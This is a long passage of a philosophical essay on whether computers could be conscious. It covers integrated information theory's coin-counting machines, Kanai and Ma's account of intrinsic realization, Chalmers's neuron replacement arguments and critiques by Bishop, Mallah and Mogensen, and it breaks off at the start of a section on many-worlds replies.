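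The proposal's main weakness is that its main evidence comes from adult humans, who are the clearest examples of conscious beings but have both the computational roles and the biological realizers. Their case therefore can't show which of the two matters. Roles and realizers don't always occur together, and Block pointed out that sophisticated AI systems are better candidates for consciousness than simple animals if roles matter most. Simple animals are better candidates if realizers matter most, because their nerve cells work much as ours do even though they compute far less. Nobody has an independent test of consciousness in either group.

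### Being alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, a view he calls biological naturalism. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, which they do partly by predicting and regulating things like heart rate and blood chemistry. This regulation extends down to the metabolism of each cell, so there is no obvious level at which a program could be separated from the living material. A computer can simulate all of this without having to keep itself alive.

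McLean argues in *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* that brains have no separate software. The firing of neurons depends on details such as the paths that neurotransmitters take and the state of the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Keeping software separate from hardware also takes energy, and there was little evolutionary pressure to do so because brains never need to install new programs.

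Functionalists can answer that consciousness is too robust to depend on such details, since small disturbances would otherwise end it. It survives the death of many neurons, as well as fevers and alcohol, which change the chemistry of the whole brain. It also seems to occur in octopuses, whose nervous systems are very unlike ours.

But alcohol does change what people feel, and a biological naturalist can hold that slight changes in chemistry change experience slightly rather than abolish it. The examples also all involve living nervous tissue, so they count against the idea that consciousness needs one exact arrangement of molecules, but not against the idea that it needs metabolism.

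Kanai and Ma ask biological naturalists what the living material contributes. If metabolism matters because of some effect it has, perhaps another material could produce the same effect. If it matters simply because it is biological, nobody has explained why. The challenge is fair, but functionalists face a similar one. *Does neural computation feel like something?* observes that only some levels of the brain's hierarchy of computations come with conscious experience, and that nobody knows why.

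### Three machines that count coins

According to *integrated information theory*, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, two systems can do the same thing but differ in experience. The theory starts from features that every experience supposedly has. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes every experience as existing for its own subject and as being specific, unified, limited in extent and structured. For a physical system to be conscious, the theory requires corresponding features in its *cause–effect power*, the capacity of its parts to affect one another.

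To measure this power, we put the system into each of its possible states and record the probability of every next state. Two quantities come out of the resulting table:

- **φₛ** measures how much the system's cause–effect power as a whole would suffer if we cut the system at its weakest point. A set of units with a higher φₛ than any set it overlaps with is a *complex*, and only complexes are conscious.
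- **Φ** measures how much structure a complex has. It adds up the contributions of *distinctions*, which are groups of units that have a cause and an effect within the complex as a group, and of *relations*, which are overlaps among those causes and effects. Φ corresponds to the amount of consciousness, while the arrangement of distinctions and relations corresponds to what the experience is like.

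On this theory, complexes can't overlap, so the Chinese nation would feel nothing as long as its citizens' brains had a higher φₛ than the nation did.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, apply the theory to three tiny machines, each of which could control a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. Each machine has three units, A, B and C, which can each be on (1) or off (0). The machine cycles through all eight possible states, moving forward one state with each coin and otherwise staying where it is.

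The machines' units affect one another differently, so the same pattern of 1s and 0s can stand for different counts in different machines. In an ordinary binary counter, for example, A changes with every coin, B changes if A was on, and C changes if A and B were both on.

| Coins so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
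| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The eighth coin returns all three units to 0 and opens the gate. No paths lead from B or C back to A, so nothing in B or C ever affects A. Cutting off influence in that direction therefore changes nothing, which means that a system with one-way wiring of this kind has a φₛ of exactly 0.

One of the three machines in the published example has one-way wiring from A to the other units, while the other two have two-way connections. Albantakis and colleagues compare them just after the first coin, when all three are in the state 100. They give the results in ibits, the theory's unit of information.

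| Machine | φₛ | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Rich two-way wiring | 2 | 21.01 |
| Sparser structure, also two-way | 2 | 3.64 |
| One-way wiring | 0 | no complex as a whole |

Three units can form at most seven distinctions (2³ − 1), and the machine with the highest Φ has six. The machine with one-way wiring splits into three small complexes. On this theory, one tollbooth has a single experience, another has a different and poorer one, and the third has no experience as a whole, although all three count coins equally well. Differences in wiring can have much larger effects. Six units in a one-way ring have a Φ of 7.65, while six in a certain lattice have a Φ of 11,452.

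The tollbooths don't have to trouble functionalists. The machines run the same computation only if we treat each of the eight states as a single item. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata divide a state into substates, and the units of the three machines go through different patterns. By his standard, the machines run three different computations, so a functionalist could agree that they have three different experiences.

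### A computer running a small system

That reply helps less when a computer simulates another system part by part. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares small systems of on–off units with a basic stored-program computer that is built from the same kind of units and simulates those systems. The computer is functionally equivalent to the system it simulates. According to integrated information theory, the two still differ in experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without reproducing our experience.

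The theory gives this result because it measures a computer's hardware, which has the same physical layout whatever program it runs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that the hardware would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, rather than form one causal whole. This would hold even if the program were a flawless simulation of a human brain, as *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out.

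A functionalist can't easily say that the computation is different this time. Suppose the computer keeps the state of each simulated unit in its own memory cell and updates the cells by the right rules. Then it seems to meet Chalmers's condition that each substate have its own region of the system. A processor produces each new set of substates by fetching and changing the contents of the cells, whereas the units of the original system act on one another directly. For Chalmers, how the transitions are produced doesn't matter as long as they are reliable, but it is decisive for φₛ.

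Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, compare experience with mass. A computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself, and in their view a computer that simulates a brain doesn't acquire the brain's cause–effect power. They accept that the computer is as real as the brain and has its own cause–effect power. Under integrated information theory, any experience the computer has depends on that power.

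Integrated information theory does not require a conscious system to be made of carbon. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain with a causal structure very like ours would be conscious. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether some computers might be conscious because of their cause–effect power rather than the functions they perform. The theory describes a system by a table of transition probabilities, so Campero and colleagues treat the causal structures it uses as probabilistic automata, the kind of machine in Putnam's 1967 proposal. For a computational functionalist, it is enough that the table holds for states in a computer's memory, but integrated information theory requires it to hold for physical units that act on one another.

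The theory therefore shows in detail how a physicalist could believe that the same computation comes with different experiences, though the theory may be false. Researchers have used measures inspired by it to distinguish conscious from unconscious people with some success. But when a person falls asleep, the brain's computation and causal structure both change, so this success can't show which one consciousness depends on. Nobody has calculated Φ for a brain, because full calculations are feasible only for idealized systems of a few units.

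Another well-known difficulty, the unfolding argument, concerns evidence. A one-way system, which has no loops, can reproduce any finite stretch of a looped system's behaviour. If the looped system is a person who reports a toothache, the one-way system gives the same report, but according to the theory it has no experience as a whole. Critics object that no experiment based on reports could support this distinction. Defenders can answer that we should test the theory on humans, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then extend it to other systems.

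Integrated information theory also makes experience depend on parts that do nothing, so anyone who gave up functionalism because of Olympia should have the same objection to it. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of five units that has a Φ of 22.26 when unit E is on. If E is off but can still switch on, Φ is somewhat lower. If E is off and can't switch on, Φ falls to 3.35 and the complex shrinks to four units. All five units are in the same states in both cases where E is off, so Maudlin would say that the experience must be the same too.

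### What simulated water shows

People who doubt that a computer could be conscious often say that simulated water doesn't make anything wet. Kanai and Ma, who also wrote *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that this objection conflates several different relations between a computer and a brain.

| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer interprets the computer's states as representing the brain's states. |
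| Implementation | The computer's states correspond to the computation's states and change as the computation specifies, for all relevant inputs and disturbances. |
| Intrinsic realization | The computer implements the computation, and the states in the correspondence make a real difference to how the computer behaves. |
| Duplication | The computer also has the brain's physical constitution. |

Simulated water is not a duplicate of water. Kanai and Ma hold that a computer would not have to duplicate a brain to be conscious, but that it would have to realize the brain's organization intrinsically, and external simulation would not be enough. Calling what the computer does a "simulation" does not settle whether it meets that requirement.

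They use "organization" to mean more than inputs and outputs. Their example has a binary input *u* and two binary variables, *x* and *y*, with *x* as the output. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if exactly one of *u* and the old *x* is 1, and 0 otherwise. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, including its starting value.

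Three devices could produce this output. The first keeps *x* and *y* in two registers and updates them. The second is a one-way circuit with a separate pair of parts for each step. The third is a table that lists the output for every series of inputs. Suppose we hold *y* at 0 throughout. In the first device, we hold one register at 0, and the output stays at 0. In the circuit, we have to hold a different part at 0 for each step, and the table has no part for *y* that we could hold. By Kanai and Ma's standard, only the device with registers has the organization of the original system.

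They then prove a conditional result. Let K(P) be the intrinsic organization of a physical system P, and let Q be some property of its experience. Assume that organization alone determines the property, so that

Q(P) = F(K(P))

for some rule F that gives the same answer for any two systems with the same organization. If a computer M has the same organization as a brain B, it follows that Q(M) = Q(B).

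As Kanai and Ma acknowledge, the result depends on the assumption, and the proof adds almost nothing to it. That assumption is the premise that was missing from the original inference. The result therefore clarifies what a functionalist has to believe, but it doesn't show that functionalism follows from physicalism.

Kanai and Ma think it also shifts the burden of proof to their opponents, who must now name the structure that a simulation lacks. That seems right for opponents who claim that simulations can't be conscious. But those who only doubt that organization is enough for consciousness haven't made that claim, and can reasonably ask why organization would be enough.

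Kanai and Ma reply to integrated information theory by questioning which units to measure. The usual analysis of a computer starts from its hardware elements, and they call this an external choice because the system's own natural units might be combinations of those elements. But Marshall and colleagues explain that the theory already allows a unit to consist of many smaller ones and to take many small steps to change its state, provided the unit is itself sufficiently integrated. A simulated neuron whose parts are scattered across a computer's memory would have trouble meeting that condition.

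The deeper disagreement is about whether one system can have experiences at several levels of detail. Integrated information theory allows experience only at the level where φₛ is highest. Kanai and Ma allow it at more than one level, so a simulated brain might have an experience even if the chips running it also had experiences. But they give no rule for which levels can have experiences. The choice of levels matters because two systems can have the same organization at one level and different organizations at another.

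### How exact the simulation has to be

McLean divides computational functionalism into two claims. *Theoretical* computational functionalism holds that a perfect simulation of a brain's physics, down to the atoms, would cause the same conscious experience as the brain. *Practical* computational functionalism holds that a coarser simulation would also cause that experience, even if it ran in real time on an ordinary kind of computer small enough to fit on the Earth's surface. A person could accept the theoretical claim but reject the practical one because they think experience depends on details too fine for any such computer to reproduce.

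McLean rejects both claims. The argument against the practical one is that brains have no separate software, so there is probably no level between biophysics and behaviour at which a program could capture everything that matters. This is a problem for anyone who expects a map of the brain's connections to be enough, though less so if a close approximation would do.

McLean argues against the theoretical claim on the grounds that experience is a feature of the world and computation is a feature of how we describe it. This is a version of the argument that computation depends on an observer. It fails if there is an acceptable rule for when a physical system implements a computation, and this section assumes there is one.

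A better reason to doubt the theoretical claim is that extra detail in a program doesn't change what the computer is made of or how it works. A program that tracks every sodium ion in a brain only stores a number for each one. The computer running it is no closer to being a physical duplicate of the brain than one running a cruder program, so neither computer feels anything if Block is right about realizers.

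Some functionalists might claim only that a simulated brain would have a *similar* experience. McLean correctly objects that this concedes too much. If the brain and the computer run the same program but have different experiences, something besides the program, such as the hardware, must help determine the experience. The objection doesn't rule out a weaker position, on which the program determines that there is an experience and the hardware affects what it is like. But on that position, running the right program is not sufficient for having a toothache.

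Kanai and Ma's treatment of approximation avoids the objection because it compares systems whose organizations differ slightly. They assume that small differences in organization make only small differences to experience, so that, for some constant L, a simulation whose organization is within a distance ε of the brain's has an experience within Lε of the brain's. The experiences may differ, but only because the systems don't run quite the same computation. Nobody knows how large L is, or whether experience is stable in this way.

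### Four ways to respond

Functionalists can respond to the gap in several ways, which differ in how much substrate independence they keep.

| Response | Is running the right program on any suitable computer still sufficient for felt experience? |
|---|---|
| Call the remaining differences non-mental | Yes |
| Put more detail into the role | Only if the detail belongs to the program and not to the hardware |
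| Limit the thesis to cognition | No, though it may be sufficient for belief or memory |
| Require particular physical mechanisms | No |

Calling the remaining differences non-mental means treating neurons and chips as no more relevant to a toothache than the hum is to the relay's counting. This keeps computational functionalism whole, but it needs an argument. Experiments on the computer can't supply one, since its reports would be the same whether or not it felt anything. Nor can Putnam's octopus. McLean points out that we know octopus pain only by the role it plays, so we can't infer that it feels like human pain unless we already assume that the role settles the feeling. The usual argument is that replacing a brain's neurons one by one with equivalent parts would not change its experience. (Even if it succeeded, some many-worlds theorists would allow the brain and the computer to differ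 in measure.)

A critic might name a physical detail that might matter, such as nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals by spreading through cell membranes. A functionalist can add the gas's effects to the functional role. If they are added only to the program, the objection remains, because the computer will contain numbers that represent the gas. Requiring the hardware itself to have the detail is a stronger answer, but then the program alone is no longer sufficient for the mental properties. Each addition also leaves fewer things that share the role. If the role included every physical detail, only exact duplicates would share it, and functionalism would imply no more than physicalism does.

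Functionalists can most easily avoid the objections from Block, Seth and integrated information theory by limiting their thesis to cognition, where it is least controversial. They would then claim only that the right computation is sufficient for capacities such as learning and memory. This narrower thesis can't be used to determine whether anything feels pain, so its defenders need another account of felt experience.

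The remaining response is to treat a function as a physical effect rather than an abstract pattern. A bird's wing and a steel wing both produce lift despite their different materials, while a flight simulator produces none. Materials still limit which effects are possible. Steel won't burn like wood, and McLean quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao's remark that a bicycle chain can't be made of just anything. On this view, a silicon device might be conscious if its parts acted on one another in the right way, but a program that only calculated those actions might not be. Maudlin holds a similar position, and the bare functionalism that Schwitzgebel describes allows for it.

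Defenders of the view that consciousness depends on particular physical effects have to say which effects matter. A useful answer would name an effect that we could look for in an unfamiliar system, as we can look for lift in an unfamiliar aircraft. It isn't enough to answer that the brain's relevant function is to produce consciousness, because everyone agrees that whatever produces consciousness is conscious.

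A theory that requires physical mechanisms, or includes facts about hardware in the functional role, can still be called functionalism, but it gives up the substrate independence that computational functionalists wanted. Such a theory is not biological chauvinism, since a machine could still qualify, but the machine would have to be built the right way, and running the right program would not be enough. Kanai and Ma's theory may also give up substrate independence. They would add chemistry, energy flow or electromagnetic fields to the required organization if experience turned out to depend on them, and an ordinary digital computer might then fail to realize that organization.

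## The neuron replacement argument and its critics

Functionalists who think that nothing mental depends on the difference between neurons and chips need an argument for this view that doesn't rely on the computer's own reports. The usual argument imagines replacing the material of a conscious person's brain a little at a time. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses this idea in two arguments for the *principle of organizational invariance*. The principle holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences.

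Functional organization here is the structure that Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata describe. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, which for a brain probably means the level of single neurons. To share an organization, two systems must also be in corresponding states. Otherwise a person's sleeping twin might count as sharing her organization without sharing her experiences.

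If Chalmers's argument is right, it establishes the premise that Kanai and Ma had to assume, that organization alone determines experience. He claims only that this holds under our laws of nature. He grants that a silicon duplicate without experience is conceivable, so even a dualist can accept the premise.

### Fading qualia

*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers supposes that a silicon system called Robot has a person's organization but no qualia, and he does so to refute the idea.

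1. The person is at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, a roaring crowd and a throbbing headache.
2. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters turn the signals that reach the chip into digital form and turn its results back into electrical and chemical signals.
3. The surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they no longer need converters between them. The surgeons carry on until no neurons are left, and the result is a copy of Robot.
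4. The organization is the same at every stage, so every system in the series says and does what the person would have.
5. If Robot feels nothing, experience must either stop suddenly somewhere in the series or fade gradually.
6. If it stops suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, wipes out a whole field of experience. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with such a jump, and any stopping point would be arbitrary.
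7. If it fades, a system halfway along, called Joe, has only faint experiences. Perhaps the uniforms look pale pink, the crowd is a distant rumble and the headache is a twinge. Joe still raves about the colours and complains about the noise.
8. Joe is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this very implausible, and concludes that Robot's experiences are as vivid as the person's.

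Chalmers offers this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof. He also denies that it repeats the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand. That puzzle depends on ignoring the vague cases between heaps and non-heaps. Chalmers considers the intermediate cases and rejects them because Joe would be mistaken about his own experiences.

Searle imagined a patient who notices that she is going blind as chips replace her neurons. She wants to cry out, but hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her head could correspond to her horror. Her remaining neurons are doing just what they did when she was calm, and Searle does not suggest that the chips are horrified.

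A brain with one chip per neuron differs from an ordinary computer running a program. To get closer to that case, Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over each other's jobs and keep written records until one clerk does everything. He thinks the same reasoning applies if the records preserve the original causal organization. Integrated information theory gives a reason to doubt that they do, because it implies that a silicon brain wired like ours could be conscious but an ordinary computer simulating a brain could not.

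### Dancing qualia

Joe's case doesn't rule out a Robot that sees blue wherever the person sees red. The systems in between might see intermediate colours just as vividly, and none of them would be badly wrong about its experience. Chalmers therefore has a second argument to address this possibility.

Suppose the person sees red and Robot sees blue, and we compare the systems in the series after surgeons have replaced 10% of the brain, 20%, 30%, and so on. Red and blue are too different to be connected by ten unnoticeable steps, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences even though they differ in at most a tenth of their material. For simplicity, we can assume that one is the original person and that the other, Bill, sees blue.

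Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in the person's head as a backup, with a switch that selects either the backup or the original neurons. With the neurons selected, an apple looks red to her. When someone flips the switch, her working brain becomes just like Bill's, so the apple should look blue. Flipping it repeatedly would make the apple alternate between red and blue for her. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of her brain, so she notices nothing, even if she is paying full attention. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

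He admits the argument has gaps. It can't rule out a shift between two very similar shades, or a change in something she isn't attending to. It doesn't directly cover a Robot that runs at a different speed, or the idea that experience depends on a system's distant past. The replaced portion also has to be fairly small, because switching half of a brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change.

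Chalmers adds that if we could do the experiment, the subject would report a constant red and become more convinced of his principle. That is true, but it is no evidence for the principle, because she would say the same thing if the colours were dancing.

Schwitzgebel (2010) holds in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change if the signal reaching the front of the brain is identical. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers has come to regard the fading qualia argument as stronger than the dancing qualia argument.

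### Whether a chip can do a neuron's job

Mallah breaks the replacement argument into four assumptions:

- The rest of the brain works as it did before.
- The person can't notice any change in consciousness.
- Since the person can't notice a change, there is none.
- Consciousness doesn't vanish at a single step.

The first of these depends partly on how complicated a neuron is. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes a 2021 study by Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London that measured how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed computer simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex. Their networks received the simulated cell's incoming signals and had to predict its voltage and whether it fired in each millisecond.

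Beniaguev and his colleagues began with a textbook neuron that adds up its inputs, whose effects fade over time, and fires when the total is high enough. A network with a single hidden unit could imitate it. For the detailed simulated cell, the first network to meet their standard had seven layers with 128 channels each, and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Further tests put the necessary depth at five to eight layers. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose response to a chemical signal depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, one hidden layer was enough.

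Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, show that a much smaller model can imitate the cell. The earlier type of network needed about 10 million adjustable parameters to predict the cell's firing well. Their design stores about 20 values that decay at different rates and combines them non-linearly with new inputs. It needed about 53,000 parameters, and a version that first groups neighbouring inputs, as the branches of a neuron do, needed about 8,000. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* has since used networks of these units to vary the complexity of each neuron separately from the number of neurons.

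So a chip could probably calculate when a neuron should fire. But these networks imitated a simulated neuron rather than a living one, and they predicted only its voltage and firing. A real neuron also releases chemicals, changes its connections and keeps itself alive, and Seth thinks these processes are what matter.

Mogensen cites the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao for the hypothesis that only something made with neurons and their supporting cells could share a conscious brain's organization. He notes that the principle of organizational invariance is compatible with this hypothesis. If both are true, the principle applies to no computer. Chalmers accepts that if silicon can't do what neurons do, no silicon system has our organization, and his principle implies nothing about silicon.

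The argument requires only that the chip affect the rest of the brain as the neuron would have, not that it do everything a neuron does. If the chip doesn't metabolize sugar but still sends every signal correctly, Joe will believe the same things about his headache, and Chalmers can still ask how Joe could be so wrong. Critics who point to the complexity of neurons therefore show that the surgery would be harder, but they don't answer the argument.

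The assumption that the person can't notice is also difficult to reject. Mallah points out that anyone who rejects it must say the mind can register things that make no difference to how the brain functions. That would be an unusual kind of dualism, and believing that consciousness depends on biology is no reason to accept it.

### Whether consciousness could end without fading

Mogensen thinks experience need neither fade nor disappear at a definite point. Suppose seeing the basketball game is a particular pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Similarly, if someone gradually replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, at some stage there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

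On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, so he isn't mistaking a faint experience for a vivid one. No step takes him from definitely conscious to definitely unconscious, so Chalmers's two options don't cover every case.

Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. They would have to accept that vivid experience ends with the replacement of a single neuron, but Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing less hard on the pencil each time, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes stay just as bright. At some point the marks no longer form a sentence, and the description of bright socks ends abruptly. In the same way, whatever carries an experience might decay gradually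 while the content of the experience stays vivid until it ends.

This reply requires consciousness to have borderline cases, or at least to depend on something that does. Many philosophers deny that it can be indeterminate whether someone is conscious. Mogensen answers that consciousness presumably evolved gradually, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures would be surprising.

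The reply also requires experience to be holistic. If surgeons replaced only the neurons for vision, we might expect Joe to lose sight, keep hearing, and wrongly believe that he still sees. Mogensen has to say that the neurons for hearing produce experience only as part of a pattern across the brain. Someone who thinks that each region produces its own share of experience can't use this reply, and has to accept that Joe is mistaken.

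Mogensen also discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez, who defend a sudden disappearance with an equation for the vividness of experience, *H*:

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

Here *L* stands for the number of active neurons on some scale. When *L* is just above −1/4, vividness can stay at about 0.71. When *L* is just below −1/4, vividness can settle only at 0, so losing one more neuron could end experience. Mogensen objects that those who offer this model give no positive reason to think experience obeys such an equation. Vividness also passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 on its way down, so experience would still fade, though perhaps only briefly.

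### Whether people can be wrong about what they feel

The remaining assumption is that if someone notices no change in their experience, there has been none. People with Anton syndrome, who are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see, seem to be counterexamples. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. Chalmers claims only that a rational system with unimpaired cognitive mechanisms can't be so badly wrong about its own experience.

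As Mogensen reports, Block objects that Joe is impaired too, because the processes Joe uses to examine his experience give completely wrong answers. Chalmers says these processes work properly because they have the same organization as the original person's. Block replies that this begs the question, since it assumes that organization alone determines whether a mind is working properly.

### Bishop's clockwork robot

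Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses Chalmers's method against him. He starts with a machine that Turing described, a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless someone applies a brake. If the brake is off for seven steps, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. A wheel without a brake would do the same. So once we know that the brake will stay off, the rule for what the wheel does when the brake is on makes no difference to what happens.

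Suppose a robot's program has whatever organization a functionalist thinks is enough for experience. Its camera faces a red square throughout, and it keeps reporting what it sees. Engineers delete the branches of the program that this run doesn't use, one at a time, until only one path is left. The original robot would have responded to a green square, but the final one would go through the same fixed series of states whatever its camera faced.

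If counterfactuals matter to consciousness, the first robot sees red and the last sees nothing, so the experience of bright red must end or begin to fade somewhere between them. But neighbouring robots in the series differ only in a branch that neither uses, and every robot reports a bright red square. Bishop concludes that they all have the same experience. He then uses Putnam's mapping to find the last robot's series of states in any ordinary object, which implies that if the first robot is conscious, every ordinary object is too.

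A functionalist could reject that last step for other reasons, for example because the object lacks the right separate parts. But most functionalists wouldn't want to attribute experience even to the clockwork robot.

In Mallah's version of the argument, the surgeons install parts that play back a fixed series of outputs, instead of chips that respond as neurons do. These outputs happen to be correct for this one occasion, so the rest of the brain works as usual and the person notices nothing. If experience can't change without the person noticing, then it survives even when every part only plays back its outputs.

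Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* quotes Chalmers's reply that the deletions would gradually destroy the system's beliefs. The fading qualia argument relies on preserving beliefs, so it doesn't apply here. As the deletions reduce the system to clockwork, belief and experience can disappear together, leaving nobody with false beliefs about vivid colours.

Bishop had tried to answer this kind of reply in advance with the example of a robot whose camera breaks. If a fault makes the camera store the image of a red square permanently, the robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program runs as before and its experience presumably doesn't change. The example shows that a system can be conscious without being sensitive to the outside world, but not that it can stay conscious when its parts stop being sensitive to one another, as they do after the deletions.

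Mallah finds two other faults in Chalmers's reply. One is that the surgeons can choose where to start. If they replace only the visual areas with replaying parts, the areas that form beliefs about experience stay intact and receive their usual signals, so the person believes she sees red. If replaying parts can't support experience, she is wrong, and Chalmers has to accept the kind of error he found so implausible in Joe.

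The reply's other fault is that opponents of functionalism can copy it. They can say that replacing neurons with ordinary chips also destroys beliefs gradually while preserving behaviour. Joe would then have no false beliefs about his headache, because he would be losing his beliefs along with his pain.

### A brain with parts missing

Mallah himself answers Bishop by rejecting the assumption that an unnoticed change is no change. He supports this with a case in which surgeons remove parts of a brain without replacing them. The rest of the brain still receives the signals the missing parts would have sent, but they come from outside, either through extraordinary luck or because someone predicted them. The rest of the brain therefore does exactly what it would have done had the brain been intact.

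The surgeons continue until only a few cells are left, and then none. Experience can't stay the same throughout, because a few cells are not enough for thought, whatever signals they receive. It is also unlikely to vanish at a single step. Mallah concludes that it becomes more and more partial. For example, someone whose brain is intact adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and is aware that she didn't have to carry a one. With some parts missing, she might be aware only of adding the tens:

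| | Awareness of the sum |
|---|---|
| Intact brain | 23 + 45 = 68, nothing to carry |
| Partial brain | 2_ + 4_ = 6_, nothing to carry |

The partial brain is not aware that 3 and 5 make 8, but it has no sign that anything is missing, because it still receives the signal that there is nothing to carry. If the surgeons remove the visual areas and leave the areas that form beliefs about experience, the partial brain will believe it sees when it doesn't. Mallah thinks people expect to notice such losses because they imagine an inner observer who watches all of experience. Even ordinary people rarely notice how little detail they see outside the centre of their vision.

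The answer to Bishop is that experience can shrink gradually as more parts of a brain replay fixed outputs, so no single deleted branch has to end it. A part that replays a fixed output affects its neighbours exactly as signals supplied from outside would. If such parts contribute nothing to experience themselves, a brain that contains them has the same experience as a brain with those parts missing.

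But the same reasoning can be used against Chalmers. An opponent of functionalism can say that silicon chips contribute nothing to experience either, and only send the remaining neurons the signals they would have received anyway. Joe would then be a partial brain with chips attached. Mallah accepts this consequence and writes that computationalism "loses one of the arguments in its favor."

### Whether a functionalist can keep both

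Functionalists want to say that experience survives when neurons are replaced by chips that respond to their inputs, but not when they are replaced by parts that replay a fixed output. The person notices no change in either case, or when parts are missing.

| What the surgeons do | Functionalist who requires counterfactuals | Someone who thinks experience needs neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Replace neurons with chips that respond as neurons do | experience stays the same | experience is eventually lost |
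| Replace neurons with parts that replay a fixed output | experience is eventually lost | experience is eventually lost |
| Remove neurons and supply their signals from outside | experience is eventually lost | experience is eventually lost |

A functionalist can consistently believe both that counterfactuals matter and that silicon can replace neurons. The chips would also have responded correctly to other signals, so they preserve the brain's organization, while parts that only replay recorded activity or are missing do not.

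The replacement argument was supposed to give opponents of functionalism a reason to believe that experience depends on organization and not on neurons. It could do so only if both sides agreed that a person can't lose experience without noticing, and functionalists now have to make exceptions. They can say that such a loss is possible only when the brain's organization changes. But opponents can just as consistently say that it is possible when neurons are replaced. To prefer the functionalist's version, we would already have to believe the argument's conclusion.

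Chalmers's restriction to unimpaired minds doesn't help, for the reason Block gives. Functionalists would call a brain with replaying parts impaired, because its parts no longer respond to one another, and their opponents would call Joe impaired because his chips don't feel anything.

Both sides can use Mogensen's appeal to vagueness. A functionalist could answer Bishop by saying that, after enough deletions, it is indeterminate whether the robot still runs the original program. This would avoid both a sudden loss of experience and a robot with faint experiences that it thinks are vivid. But someone who accepts this answer can hardly object when a biological theorist says it is indeterminate whether Joe still has the relevant brain activity.

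Functionalists could try to save the replacement argument by giving up the counterfactual requirement and accepting that replaying parts preserve experience. They would then need another way to exclude rocks, and would still have to deal with the missing parts, since a few remaining cells can't have a whole person's experience, whether or not counterfactuals matter.

The argument keeps some force against opponents who trust introspection completely. Unless they adopt something like Mogensen's view, they can't say that chips lack experience without also saying that Joe is wrong about his own. But functionalists who use the argument this way only show a tension in their opponents' beliefs, and they can't rely on the same trust in introspection themselves. Mallah is not much troubled by the loss, because he never found it plausible that a system with a person's organization could lack the person's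 consciousness, but people who do find it plausible will need a different argument to persuade them otherwise.

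## Many-worlds replies

Functionalists who require correct counterfactuals have to explain how events that never happen can matter to what someone feels. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, those events do happen. Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its *wavefunction*, which can contain several incompatible courses of events at once, such as one in which a radioactive atom has decayed and one in which it hasn't. Each course of events has a number called its *amplitude*. In the textbook account, the wavefunction collapses to a single outcome when someone checks the atom. The *Born rule* gives the probability of each outcome as its squared amplitude. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed doing without the collapse, so that every outcome occurs. *Decoherence and Ontology* (Wallace 2011) explains how the outcomes separate. Air, light and other surroundings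 quickly record which course of events is under way, and from then on the different courses hardly interfere with one another. This process is called *decoherence*, and each of the nearly independent courses is a *branch*. For example, the weather is chaotic enough to magnify quantum differences, so tomorrow it will be sunny in some branches and rainy in others.

### Klara in another branch

Maudlin's Olympia does exactly the same things on its original row of troughs whether the idle copies of Klara can take over or a piece of metal jams their gears.

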